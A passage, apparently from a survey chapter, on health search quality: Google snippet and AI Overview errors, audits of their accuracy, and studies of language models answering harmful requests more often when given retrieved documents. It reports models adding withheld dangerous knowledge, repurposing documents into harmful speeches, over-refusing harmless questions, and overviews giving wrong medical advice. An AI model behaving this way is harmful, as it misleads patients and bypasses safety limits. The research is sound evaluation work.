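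That is a good defence of the experiment, but a search company would still need a way to find the answer. The organisers called this one of the challenges of health search. In 2022 they made it part of the task by withholding the answers until after the evaluation and asking teams to predict them.

Pradeep and Lin first tried to get the answers from the web. They ran Vera on the 50 highest-ranked documents for each question and chose the answer with the higher average score. This gave the right answer for 68% of the questions. It also gave a yes for 48% of the questions whose correct answer was no, so averaging across web pages reproduces their bias in favor of treatments. GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, got 86% right without any documents, and combining the two methods raised this to 88%. With the combined predictions, the search system's helpful compatibility was 0.346 and its harmful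 compatibility 0.089, compared with 0.360 and 0.080 with the true answers, so by this measure Vera kept most of its benefit when the true answers weren't available.

An accuracy of 88% means six wrong answers in 50 questions, and a wrong answer makes Vera score harmful pages above helpful ones. In the example about ice, changing the answer to yes gives the page that recommends ice a score of 0.875 and the page that warns against it a score of 0. The team appears to have tested this on purpose. Several of its 2022 runs have "neg" in their names, and the "neg" answer predictions have an accuracy of 14%, exactly what reversing predictions that are 86% right would give. NIST reports that one such search run, hm22_ref_neg.mdt5, had a harmful compatibility of 0.245, compared with 0.116 for a Vera run from the same year. Both had an nDCG for usefulness of 0.73.

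Another weakness is that each topic must have a yes or no answer, although the evidence for many treatments is inconclusive. Pogacar and colleagues included "inconclusive" among the three options they gave their students. The organisers could choose topics with clearer answers, but search engines also have to handle questions that don't have them.

A clear answer may still be wrong for some readers. If the track had included the honey question, the organisers would presumably have answered yes. They would then have listed the page with no warning about babies as helpful and "Honey does nothing for a cough" as harmful, but for the parent of a baby those labels should be reversed.

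## Google's snippets and AI Overviews on health questions

The TREC health track scored lists of whole documents. Google often shows an AI Overview or a passage copied from one page above such a list. Either can misrepresent a good page and give bad advice, which grading the page won't reveal.

### The seizure snippet

The featured snippet, the older of the two, is a box that shows "a little piece of a website". According to its help page, Google displays one when it thinks a short passage can give people the answer they want. The system copies the passage from the website, so it can't invent a fact, but it can leave out the surrounding text.

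In October 2021, a screenshot of Google's snippet for "had a seizure now what" spread on Twitter. The snippet presented actions such as holding the person down and putting something in their mouth as instructions. It came from a University of Utah hospital page, which reportedly listed them as things not to do. The evidence is the screenshot and press reports from the time, so it is unclear how many people saw the snippet.

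The page was relevant, accurate and from a good source, so an assessor would have had good reason to grade it highly. The system made the list harmful by extracting it without the words that marked it as a warning. Checking each line of the snippet against the page might not catch this error, because every line appeared there.

A user could have found the mistake by opening the page, but someone watching a seizure has little time to do that. Snippets may also discourage checking. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, cite research by Bink and colleagues that found snippets could lead users to overestimate how trustworthy the information was.

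### Glue and rocks in 2024

Google launched AI Overviews in the US on 14 May 2024. Within about a week, users were sharing answers that recommended putting glue on pizza and eating a rock a day. Quartz traced these answers to Reddit forums and satirical news sites. The sources were unsuitable, and the generator presented jokes as fact.

In a blog post of 30 May, *AI Overviews: About last week*, Google admitted to some "odd and erroneous overviews" but said that people had also shared "a very large number of faked screenshots". It blamed the rock answer on a data void, since few pages besides satire addressed the question. Another viral screenshot showed an overview suggesting that a depressed user jump off the Golden Gate Bridge. Google said that such overviews about depression had never appeared.

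### The Guardian's examples

The Guardian published a more careful investigation in January 2026. Its reporters ran health searches and showed the overviews to charities and medical experts. The table draws on three accounts of the findings: Search Engine Journal's *The Guardian: Google AI Overviews Gave Misleading Health Advice*, Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews as Industry Goes All-In on Healthcare* and eMarketer's *AI Overviews stumble on some health queries*.

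| Search | What the overview reportedly contained | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer and diet | Advice to avoid high-fat foods | "Completely incorrect", and could leave patients too unwell for treatment (Pancreatic Cancer UK) |
| "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" | "Masses of numbers, little context" | No allowance for age, sex, ethnicity or nationality |
| "vaginal cancer symptoms and tests" | A Pap test, listed as a test for vaginal cancer | "Completely wrong information" (the Eve Appeal, a cancer charity) |
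| Psychosis and eating disorders | Wording not given | "Very dangerous advice" in some summaries (Mind, a mental health charity) |

Sources disagree about the dietary advice. eMarketer says that it "isn't wrong but lacks crucial context", because patients could end up eating too few calories during treatment. But Pancreatic Cancer UK's *What diet should I eat with pancreatic cancer?* says that patients don't need to avoid any foods because of the disease, and that those who have lost weight should choose foods such as butter and full-fat milk over low-fat products. Fatty meals require more PERT, which replaces the digestive enzymes a damaged pancreas no longer supplies, but the charity tells patients to adjust their enzyme dose and keep eating normally.

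By that guidance, the overview was wrong as general advice and most dangerous for patients who were losing weight. The published accounts don't identify the page it drew on. A source may have recommended eating less fat, or the generator may have used advice meant for people with another condition.

The liver ranges are a clearer case of an answer given without knowing the searcher's circumstances. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an overview gives 50 as the upper limit for a liver enzyme, while the laboratory that tested a particular woman uses 35. Her result of 42 is high by her laboratory's range, but the overview would lead her to think it is normal. Her query didn't include her sex, age or laboratory, so any single range risked being wrong for her. The British Liver Trust (2026), the charity that raised the problem, points out that many people with liver disease have no symptoms until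 the late stages. A blood test may be their only early warning, and someone who thinks the result is normal may skip the follow-up appointment.

The Pap test claim is wrong for every reader, because the test examines cells from the cervix to screen for cervical cancer. A woman with symptoms and a recent clear test might wrongly conclude that the result rules out vaginal cancer. The mistake may have come from a source page, or the generator may have mixed up two cancers described close together. Nobody outside Google can tell which without the overview's sources. The mental health examples are even harder to explain, because the accounts quote the criticism but not the advice.

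### Google's reply

Google told the Guardian that many of the examples were "incomplete screenshots", but that from what it could assess, the overviews linked "to well-known, reputable sources" and recommended expert advice. It said the "vast majority" of overviews were "factual and helpful", and that their accuracy was "on a par" with other Search features, including featured snippets. It also said that it continuously improves their quality and takes action under its policies when an overview misinterprets a page or misses context. Google later told Gizmodo that its own clinicians had reviewed the examples and found that "in many instances, the information was not inaccurate" and that high-quality websites supported it.

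The complaint about screenshots is reasonable, since cropping can remove a caveat and some of the images shared in 2024 were fake. Running the search again doesn't reliably show whether a screenshot is accurate, because the Guardian found that the same search could produce different summaries at different times, drawn from different sources.

The point about reputable sources is weaker, because the seizure snippet linked to a university hospital but gave the reverse of the hospital's advice. A link to a reputable page doesn't show that the answer preserved the page's meaning.

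The clinicians and the charities may both be right about the liver test ranges. The numbers could be accurate for some people and still mislead the person searching, like the honey page with no warning about babies.

Describing overviews as "on a par" with snippets doesn't establish that either feature is accurate. Google gave no error rate for either one in these statements.

### Removing summaries by query

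On 11 January 2026, the Guardian reported that Google had removed the overviews for two of the liver queries. Gizmodo checked two days later and found short excerpts from ordinary results in their place. But reporters who searched for "LFT reference range" still got an overview at first, according to Business Standard's *Google removes some AI health summaries after wrong advice sparks alarm*. Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026) reports the same warning from Vanessa Hebditch of the British Liver Trust.

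LFT stands for liver function test. People who type the abbreviation have probably seen it on a form or heard it from a doctor, so they may be more likely than most to have a test result to interpret. If so, the removal missed some of the people who most needed protection. At the end of January, the British Liver Trust welcomed the removal but said other wordings could still bring up a misleading overview.

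Withholding an overview is a harm-aware signal that, like the crisis box for suicide searches, changes the display and depends on recognising the query. Google was withholding some overviews before the Guardian's investigation. In April 2025, Hu and colleagues found 157 overviews that were in the code of results pages but hidden from users. Of these, 16% had low relevance to the query, compared with about 1% of the visible ones. Many of the hidden overviews contained anti-vaccination or anti-abortion material. The researchers could not see the rule Google used to hide them.

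Google wouldn't comment on individual removals, but it told the Guardian that it had left the overviews on cancer and mental health in place because they linked to well-known and reputable sources.

### Where the warning goes

Google has also said that AI Overviews "will inform people when it's important to seek out expert advice". The Guardian's Andrew Gregory disputed this in February 2026 in *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, arguing that the company endangers people by playing down its warnings that the medical advice may be wrong. People who don't read past the summary won't see a disclaimer placed under it.

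Moving the disclaimer to the top would help some readers more than others. A patient with pancreatic cancer can't learn from "This is not medical advice" that the sentence about fat is the one to ignore. Someone with a liver result would know what to check after reading "Your laboratory's range may be different," but a warning that specific has to be part of the answer, so the generator must be able to identify what could go wrong.

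### Babies, pregnancy and missing safeguards

The Guardian's reporters looked for bad answers, so their examples can't show how common bad answers are. Measuring that requires a sample of queries chosen before anyone sees the results.

Hu and colleagues built a set of test questions from real Bing searches about pregnancy and baby care. They picked 1,037 questions, balanced as far as possible between types such as "when" and "how to". They added 471 more by writing 157 yes-or-no questions in three versions each, for example "Can infants have juice?" and the same question phrased with "Is it safe" and "Is it unsafe". In April 2025, they ran all 1,508 on Google from a New York address, and people coded the answers by hand.

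| Measure | AI Overviews | Featured snippets |
|---|---|---|
| Appeared for the query | 84% | 33% |
| Highly relevant to the query | 97% | 89% |
| Advised seeing a health professional | 11% | 7% |

By these measures, the overviews did slightly better than the snippets, which is consistent with Google's "on a par". However, the coders did not check medical accuracy. The low rate of safeguards is not an error rate either, because many questions don't call for a doctor and Hu and colleagues had no standard for which ones do. Still, an audit of relevance alone would have given the overviews near-perfect scores and missed that nine in ten lacked safeguards.

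Google displayed both an overview and a snippet for 322 queries, and the two were inconsistent in about a third of cases. Just under 2% of the pairs contradicted each other directly, such as "safe" against "unsafe". Another 19% gave different numbers, and 12% differed in other ways, such as the conditions they attached to the advice. For questions beginning with "when", 57% of the pairs gave different numbers. The coders didn't establish which answer was right, but a user who reads only one box can't tell when the other gives a conflicting number.

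The audit also tested whether asking if something was "safe" or "unsafe" swayed the overview's answer towards the user's wording, and found no evidence that it did.

### Marking overviews against physicians' criteria

Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) measured accuracy in *Does the Citation Matter?*. Between 16 and 18 September 2026, they sent Google 3,611 questions from HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark of realistic health conversations. AI Overviews appeared for 96.4% of the questions and averaged 283 words.

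Physicians wrote a separate marking scheme for each HealthBench question. A response might gain 7 points for saying that antibiotics don't treat viral infections, or lose 8 for recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed one. The score is the total divided by the most points a response could earn. An overview that earns 12 of 20 possible points scores 60%, but a claim with an 8-point penalty would lower that to 20%. Harmful claims therefore subtract from the score, whereas the relevance grades used to calculate nDCG don't go below zero.

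GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, graded the answers. On a sample that physicians also graded, its grades matched the physicians' slightly more closely than the physicians' grades matched one another's.

| Measure | Overviews marked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Points earned for accuracy | 3,016 | 54.2% |
| Points earned for completeness | 2,922 | 21.6% |
| Passed a general check for factual errors | 861 | 93.4% |
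| Made a specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claim that physicians had listed | 2,065 | 22.2% |
| Referred emergencies to care with appropriate urgency | 413 | 94.9% |

About 7% of overviews failed the general check for errors, while 22% failed the specific one, including 28% of the overviews that had passed the general check. One of the listed errors was advice to measure blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. That advice may sound responsible to a marker who hasn't been told what is wrong with it. Google's claim that the vast majority of overviews are factual could therefore be true by a general check even if that check misses dangerous details.

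The 22.2% covers only questions for which a physician had anticipated a particular mistake, so it shouldn't be read as the error rate for all health searches. If none of the other overviews contained such a claim, the share across all 3,474 marked overviews would be about 13%. The questions were also much longer than ordinary searches, with a median of 31 words, but Agnoli and colleagues' main conclusions held when they repeated the analysis on single questions of 44 words or fewer.

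Omissions accounted for 89% of the accuracy points that overviews lost, and stated errors for 11%. The omissions are partly due to length, because the physicians wrote their criteria for somewhat longer answers. An omission can be harmless, but it can also leave out the line about babies under one. The emergency result is encouraging by comparison, though overviews still didn't convey the right urgency for 5% of the 413 questions, or about 21.

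### What the citations support

The same audit tested Google's defence that overviews rest on good sources. The overviews cited only 44.4% of the top five ordinary results. They relied more on commercial health publishers such as WebMD and Healthline, and less on government and academic health sites. The overviews' sources scored lower on four of six credibility criteria, but the differences were small.

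This suggests that the harm-aware signals in Google's ordinary ranking, including whatever it has learned from YMYL ratings, only partly carry over to the overview. An overview can draw on pages far below the top five, including some weaker pages that those signals pushed down.

The larger problem was that the overviews often made claims their cited pages did not support. Agnoli and colleagues used a trained classifier to judge whether the cited pages supported each cited statement. It found support for 47.1% of the 12,175 statements it could check. People who checked a sample were more lenient, and correcting for this raised the estimate to 56.7%, with a plausible range from 45% to 69%. A further fifth of all statements in the overviews were factual claims with no citation. When one parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head, the overview included advice to keep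 the child awake, which none of the cited pages gave.

Other audits found fewer unsupported claims. *Does the Citation Matter?* compares its result with that of *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), which found that 11% of claims were unsupported. That audit used simpler, non-medical questions and a different judge, so the gap doesn't show that health answers are five times worse.

An unsupported statement isn't necessarily false, and Agnoli and colleagues found no relationship between how well an overview's statements matched its citations and its score on the physicians' criteria. Overviews with no citations scored about the same as the rest, 40.4% against 39.2% for accuracy and completeness together. Agnoli and colleagues suggest that Gemini, the model behind the overviews, may rely mostly on what it learned in training, or may write the answer first and then look for matching pages.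 The pages may also be out of date or depart from medical consensus. Researchers would have to compare Gemini's answers with and without documents to distinguish between these explanations.

Whatever the cause, users can't treat citations as evidence that an overview is accurate. The errors in the Guardian's examples are also harder to diagnose, because the page linked beside a wrong answer may not be the source of the error.

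CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* describes a February 2025 audit of five chatbots, including ChatGPT and Gemini, in which about half of the answers were poor. The audit did not cover AI Overviews, and the models tested are now well over a year old.

### Late 2026

Google still shows AI Overviews for most health queries, at least those phrased as questions. In December 2025 data cited by eMarketer, 89% of healthcare keywords produced one. An earlier, broader analysis by Ahrefs, a search data company, found them for 44.1% of medical "your money or your life" (YMYL) queries, according to Search Engine Journal. The difference is probably partly due to timing and the choice of queries. Users seem fairly cautious. In a July 2025 survey also cited by eMarketer, 55% considered AI Overviews on health somewhat reliable and only 8% considered them very reliable.

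Google warns in *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* that the summaries "can and will make mistakes" and tells users to check important information in more than one place. Users can't turn the feature off, but after searching they can choose a filter that shows only links.

Google agreed to make the sources in its overviews clearer after a ruling by UK regulators in June 2026 (Maxwell, 2026, *Google to Add Clearer Sources In AI Searches*). Clearer links help readers who check them, but the cited pages may still not support the text. Also in June, a German court held Google liable for false answers in AI Overviews (Bonk, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers*). In October, Schwartz noticed that some desktop results no longer had the label identifying them as overviews, which makes it harder for users to tell that a language model wrote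 the text (Schwartz, 2026, *Google AI Overviews Label Missing On Some AI Overviews*).

In November, health charities including Macmillan, Cancer Research UK and the British Heart Foundation asked the UK government in an open letter to set safety standards for AI-generated health information. Liver UK (2026), which signed it, says the charities want answers based on trusted UK sources, with details of support services. A page that is correct for Americans can harm a British reader, for example if it gives different test ranges.

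The charities also want monitoring of how AI-generated information affects patient safety. The audits assessed the overviews' content but not what readers did next, which outsiders have little way to find out. Menczer (2026) argues in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* that when an AI answer harms someone, no record of it exists outside the company's platform. If a patient skipped a liver appointment because an overview made a result look normal, the clinic would probably record only a missed appointment.

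## Do language models answer harmful requests more often when given documents?

Researchers can ask a model they run themselves or rent the same question with and without documents and compare the answers. Nobody outside Google can do this with AI Overviews, so outsiders can't see which errors would remain without the documents. The largest such comparisons use harmful requests, which a model should refuse, such as questions about how to commit a crime or build a weapon. Innocent health questions, which a model should answer, need a separate test.

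Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, mostly in conversations without documents. Adding documents may therefore affect whether a model refuses, even when they come from a trusted source and give the model reliable information.

In these studies, a document is "unsafe" if it contains an answer to a harmful request. That differs from the "harmful document" of earlier sections, which would hurt a reader who believed it. For example, an accurate encyclopaedia article about an old weapon can be unsafe for one request but harmless to someone reading it for a history class.

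### Eleven models and five paragraphs of Wikipedia

An and colleagues asked eleven language models 5,592 harmful questions from nine existing datasets. The questions covered 16 categories based on OpenAI's usage policy, from malware and fraud to political campaigning and personal legal, financial or medical advice. Each model answered every question once without documents and once with the five Wikipedia paragraphs that BM25 ranked highest. The researchers then classified the answers as safe or unsafe using Llama Guard 2, a language model that Meta trained for this task.

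Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of the questions (about 17) without documents and 9.2% (more than 500) with them. Its unsafe answers fell into seven of the 16 categories without documents and into all 16 with them. Eight of the eleven models changed markedly.

Unsafe documents were the obvious possible cause of the unsafe answers, so An and colleagues checked the documents with two judge models and reviewed the results by hand. They called a set of five paragraphs unsafe if at least one paragraph contained an unsafe answer to the question. Only 5.3% of the sets were unsafe, mostly because they described well-known malware. The table shows how often some of the models gave unsafe answers.

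| Model | No documents | Safe documents | Unsafe documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.5% | 2.7% | 11.2% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Mistral-V0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| Zephyr-Beta | 38.5% | 36.7% | 76.9% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |

The 9.2% for Llama-3-8B is the average of its last two figures, weighted by how common each kind of set was:

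0.947 × 7.9% + 0.053 × 31.5% ≈ 7.5% + 1.7% = 9.2%

Safe sets therefore account for about 82% of the model's unsafe answers. Removing every unsafe paragraph would lower the rate of unsafe answers only to about 7.9%, assuming the model then answered the affected questions unsafely as often as it did the others.

The two kinds of document set were retrieved for different questions, so the gap between 7.9% and 31.5% does not isolate the effect of unsafe documents. The unsafe sets came mainly from malware questions, and malware was already one of this model's weakest categories without documents.

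Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, answered harmful requests about as often with safe documents as with none. An and colleagues also gave each of the eleven models 445 harmless questions whose answers appeared in the retrieved paragraphs. Claude got 77.8% right, the highest score, so it wasn't ignoring the documents.

Gemma-7B, a small Google model, became slightly safer when given safe documents because it was bad at finding information in them. It answered only 42.5% of the harmless questions correctly and refused 22.2% of them, often because it wrongly concluded that the paragraphs held nothing relevant. No other model refused more than 4.7%. An and colleagues call Gemma's safety "deceptive" because a model that can't find harmless answers in its documents won't find many dangerous ones either.

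Zephyr also changed little with safe documents, but its developers had removed its safety training, so it had little safety to lose.

### From a safe document to an unsafe answer

When An and colleagues read a sample of unsafe answers that followed safe documents, they found two patterns.

Sometimes the model repurposed the document. In one case, it turned a text about why people deny climate change and how to respond to them into a misleading speech in favour of denial. In other cases, despite instructions to use only the documents, the model added material from its training that it would have withheld if asked without documents.

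They suspect that safety training doesn't carry over to summarising sources because the task is unlike the conversations in which the model learned to refuse. In their account, the model treats the request as an ordinary summarising task and, once it has begun to answer, uses whatever it knows to give a helpful response. They did not examine the models' internal workings, so this remains a hypothesis.

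Some of their other results are consistent with this. In a separate run, they told the models to use their own knowledge as well as the documents, and the rate of unsafe answers hardly changed, which suggests that the instruction to use only the documents had not restrained the models much. Yet Llama-3-8B could follow that instruction. Given random paragraphs with the harmless questions, it answered only 0.3% correctly, so it was not falling back on its training. It seems to go beyond its documents mainly when they are related to the question.

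A single document was enough to change the models' behaviour, and more documents tended to make it worse. Because BM25 chose the documents, the experiment could not separate the effect of their subject from the effect of the amount of text.

### One question under four conditions

Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, separated them by choosing the documents themselves. Each of their 346 harmful questions has an answer somewhere in Wikipedia. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write questions from articles with usable dangerous detail, then picked a roughly even number from each of 20 kinds of harm. Every model answered every question under four conditions:

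- **No documents.** The model used only its own knowledge.
- **Answer present.** The model received the article that contains the answer.
- **On-topic without the answer.** The model received articles on the same subject, usually three. Another model checked that none of them answered the question.
- **Random.** The model received articles on harmless, unrelated subjects such as birds or gardening, again usually three.

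They tested five open models with between 7 and 14 billion parameters, all small by current standards. The table shows how often Claude Opus 4.7 judged that each model's response gave the specific dangerous answer.

| Model | No documents | Answer present | On-topic | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
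| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

These rates measure accuracy. To measure harm, Indira Saravanan and Fraser used three automated judges and counted a response as unsafe if at least two flagged it. The harm rates were lower than the accuracy rates, partly because the judges passed some responses they probably should have flagged. Still, harm was highest for every model when the answer was present and lowest overall with random documents.

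With on-topic documents, Gemma, Llama and Ministral were as harmful as they were without documents, or less so. Phi was slightly more harmful, but its level of harm was still very low. Only Qwen became clearly more harmful.

Qwen's responses to one question about a weapon show how this can happen. Without documents, it refused. With random documents, its response noted only that they did not contain the details. With on-topic documents, its response noted the same but then listed steps anyway. This is the use of internal knowledge that An and colleagues described, and here the subject of the documents seems to have triggered it.

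The amount of text does not explain these results well. The on-topic condition usually supplied three articles and the answer-present condition only one, yet the single article reduced safety far more. The random condition is a weaker test of length than it looks because some of its articles were very short, including one of 32 characters.

The models that did best on harmless questions tended to give fewer dangerous answers (a correlation of −0.70). Indira Saravanan and Fraser had expected models that handle documents well to be more dangerous when the documents contained the answer. With only five models, the correlation could be chance, but it suggests that a grounded model can be safe without being a poor reader like the older Gemma-7B.

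### Refusing and failing to find

A model may decline a harmful request because it is dangerous or because the documents don't contain the answer. Most safety tests count both as a success. Indira Saravanan and Fraser used another language model to sort refusals by the reason given. They found that refusals for lack of information generally became more common when the model was given on-topic documents, and even more common when it was given random ones.

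When asked about a way to kill people, Phi-4 without documents called the request inappropriate and suggested contacting the authorities or a support organisation. When given random documents, it replied that they were about gardening and did not cover the subject.

Both replies are safe, but the second depends on what the retriever found. A better retriever or a larger index could remove the reason for declining. The reply about gardening also offers no warning or source of help to a user in danger. That matters for questions about suicide and self-harm. On these questions, Ministral and Qwen became more harmful when the documents contained the answer, while the other three models stayed relatively safe.

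Two people checked 100 of the program's labels and agreed with about 85% of them. In most of the disputed cases, they thought the response was not a refusal, because the model said it lacked the information and then supplied some. Counts of refusals for lack of information may therefore include some answers.

Models can also appear cautious because they struggle with a language. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, gave models harmful requests and web pages in varying languages. When four small models had to respond in Chinese or Hindi, 40.0% of the checked responses that a judge had classed as not harmful were genuine refusals. Another 51.5% cited difficulty with the language or were too confused to be usable. Measuring only the rate of harmful answers would count all of these responses as safe.

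Documents can also make a model refuse harmless questions, an error that *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) tries to correct. A low rate of harmful answers is therefore more informative alongside a score for how well the same model answers harmless questions from documents. An and colleagues and Indira Saravanan and Fraser both report such a score, measured on a separate set of questions with its own documents.

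### Why the two studies disagree about safe documents

Both studies found that a model's safety without documents does not guarantee its safety with them. Adding documents changed the models' safety rankings less than it changed how often they answered harmful requests. In both studies, the models that were safest without documents were mostly among the safest with them, though Qwen fell from third safest without documents to least safe when given the answer or on-topic documents.

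The two studies found different effects for safe documents. Adding them raised Llama-3-8B's rate of unsafe answers from 0.3% to 7.9% in the older study, but clearly raised harm for only one model in five in the newer one.

The corpus probably explains little of the difference between the two studies, since both used Wikipedia. But An and colleagues supplied paragraphs that shared words with the request, while Indira Saravanan and Fraser supplied the openings of articles on the same subject as the request, up to about 12,000 characters each. The paragraphs may have matched the requests more closely than the article openings did.

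Both teams also gave the models nearly the same instruction, which was to use only the documents. The newer models may have followed it more closely. With random documents, Gemma-3-12B gave the dangerous answer to 2.0% of the questions, although it could answer 25.7% from its own knowledge. An operator who lets the model use its own knowledge might not see that drop, and Indira Saravanan and Fraser did not test such an instruction.

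A more likely cause is the kind of request. Many of An and colleagues' requests are for a piece of writing, such as a guide or a speech, and almost any document on the subject can supply material for that. The newer benchmark leaves out requests to generate harmful content, and its questions are about particular facts. If the documents don't contain the fact, the model can't produce it by rearranging them, so repurposing, one of the two patterns in the older study, had less chance to occur in the newer one.

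The newer study also defined safe documents more strictly. An and colleagues called a paragraph unsafe only if two judge models agreed, so a partial answer might have passed as safe. Indira Saravanan and Fraser excluded even partial answers from the on-topic condition and counted them as answers in the answer-present condition, where they made up 42% of cases. Some of the documents behind the 7.9% figure might therefore have belonged in the newer study's answer-present condition.

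The choice of models also matters. *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) paired 320 harmful requests with real web pages and had GPT-4o grade the responses of eight open models from 1 (full refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The average score was 1.80 without a page and 2.47 with a relevant page pasted into the prompt. When the model fetched the page itself, which is closer to how a search agent works, the average was 2.66 for relevant pages and 1.72 for irrelevant ones.

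Relevant pages raised the average score even when they argued against the harmful behaviour. When the models fetched such pages, the average was 2.25, and seven of the eight models scored higher than they did without a page. Three of the eight models also appear in the newer benchmark.

| Model | Score without a page | Score with an opposing page | Harm with on-topic documents in RAG-Safety-Bench |
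|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 1.97 | 2.90 | clearly higher than without documents |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.76 | 1.93 | about the same or lower |
| Gemma-3-12B | 2.02 | 1.97 | about the same or lower |

The two experiments gave largely consistent results for these three models. Qwen is strongly affected and the other two are not, although Llama's score is less reliable because nearly half of its outputs were misplaced attempts to use a tool. So some models do appear to be sensitive to safe, relevant text, while others are barely affected by it. Opposing pages also reliably raised the scores of Granite-3.1-8B and Phi-4-mini, so the sensitivity isn't confined to the Qwen family.

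Nawal and colleagues also found that the responses often contained harmful details that were not on the page. When they masked the page's words about the dangerous subject but kept its disapproving tone, the models went back to refusing. This supports the idea that the subject of the text activates knowledge the model would otherwise withhold. The comparisons between pages with different attitudes are less certain than those between relevant and irrelevant pages, because the pages also differed in length, source and wording.

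### How far to trust the judges

All these rates depend on language models that decide what counts as unsafe. The three judges in RAG-Safety-Bench were Llama Guard 3, Google's ShieldGemma and WildGuard, from the research institute Ai2. Indira Saravanan and Fraser measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

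A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would give. Suppose one judge flags 15% of responses and another flags 20%, independently. They would both flag 3% and both pass 68%, so they would agree on 71% by chance. If they agree on 85%, kappa is (0.85 − 0.71)/(1 − 0.71), or about 0.48.

The three pairs of judges had kappas of 0.66, 0.48 and 0.47, so two of the pairs agreed only moderately. An and colleagues report 85% agreement between Llama Guard 2 and a second judge but no kappa. If those two flagged answers about as often as the judges in the example, their agreement was also moderate.

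Much of the disagreement depends on the type of harm. ShieldGemma flagged 0.2% of responses about fraud, compared with 14.8% for Llama Guard and 16.2% for WildGuard. Its four policies cover dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexual material, and none is specifically about fraud. But ShieldGemma flagged 33.0% of responses about chemical weapons, more than either of the other two.

Personal advice is even harder to judge. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) compared six judge models and found them more reliable on violence than on advice in regulated fields such as finance. Claude Haiku 4.5 stood out by classing most of the advice as unsafe, on the grounds that a language model should not give it. An and colleagues included legal, financial and medical advice, and the newer benchmark did not,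 so this category, on which judges disagree, may explain some of the gap between their results. It can't explain the whole gap, because Llama-3-8B became less safe in all 16 categories.

A judge may also make more mistakes when a model has documents. A refusal is easy to recognise as safe, but a summary of harmless paragraphs can look like compliance when it responds to a harmful request, and the judge may flag it. If so, part of the 7.9% consists of harmless summaries, though the examples that An and colleagues read by hand show that not all of it does.

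Despite their disagreements, the three judges in the newer study showed broadly the same pattern across the four conditions. Voorhees defended relevance judgments on the same grounds, arguing that assessors can differ on many items and still give much the same comparison. The ranking of the conditions is therefore more trustworthy than any single percentage.

Retrieved documents can also change the verdicts of judge models. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five judge models on the same answers with and without the retrieved documents. The documents were harmless, but including them changed about 8% of the verdicts. The researchers checked a sample of 150 changed verdicts by hand and found that 64% had gone from right to wrong. An and colleagues avoided this problem because their judge read only the question and the answer. A company that uses a judge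 model as a filter and lets it read the documents would risk the same errors.

### A better match brings the dangerous answer closer

The models were safest when given random documents, but such documents don't help answer requests. A relevance assessor would grade the random articles lowest, the on-topic articles higher and the article with the answer highest. The share of dangerous answers rises in the same order for all five models, from 0.9% to 18.8% to 90.7% for Ministral. If relevance is the only goal, improving the retriever moves the share of dangerous answers to harmful requests towards the level seen with the article that contains the answer.

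BehnamGhader, Meade and Reddy (2025), in *Exploiting Instruction-Following Retrievers for Malicious Information Retrieval*, measured how often retrievers find harmful passages. They mixed 520 such passages, one for each of 520 malicious queries, with text from Wikipedia. Karpukhin and colleagues' retriever ranked the matching passage first for 16.0% of the queries, while LLM2Vec, a newer retriever built on a large language model, did so for 61.4%. LLM2Vec was also better at harmless questions, ranking a correct passage first for 50.9% of a set of real Google queries, compared with 44.5% for the older retriever. Across the six retrievers tested, performance on malicious queries was strongly correlated with performance on harmless ones.

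Two of the retrievers were built on safety-trained models, but this made little difference to what they retrieved. When Llama-3-8B received ten passages from one of the stronger retrievers, a judge flagged 67.1% of its answers as harmful. A language model had written the harmful passages to fit the queries, so real harmful pages might be harder to find.

How much removing unsafe documents could help depends on how common they are. Only 5.3% of the document sets in the Wikipedia study were unsafe, so most of the unsafe answers came from safe sets. Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers 7.9% of the time with safe sets and 31.5% of the time with unsafe ones. If those rates stayed the same, the two kinds of set would contribute about equally once 20% of sets were unsafe (0.80 × 7.9% ≈ 0.20 × 31.5% ≈ 6.3%). The open web probably contains more dangerous answers than Wikipedia, so an operator who searches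 it would have more to gain from filtering.

The filter would have to recognise those documents. Nawal and colleagues ran Llama Guard 3 on their web pages, and it flagged only 39.4% of the pages that directly supplied what the harmful request asked for. It also flagged 18.8% of the pages that opposed the harmful behaviour. These may include the prevention pages that a user in danger most needs.

### Commercial models

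Indira Saravanan and Fraser tested no commercial models, because asking the questions would have broken the providers' terms of service. Their study therefore gives no direct evidence about current commercial systems, which are usually much larger and may also filter requests, documents and answers.

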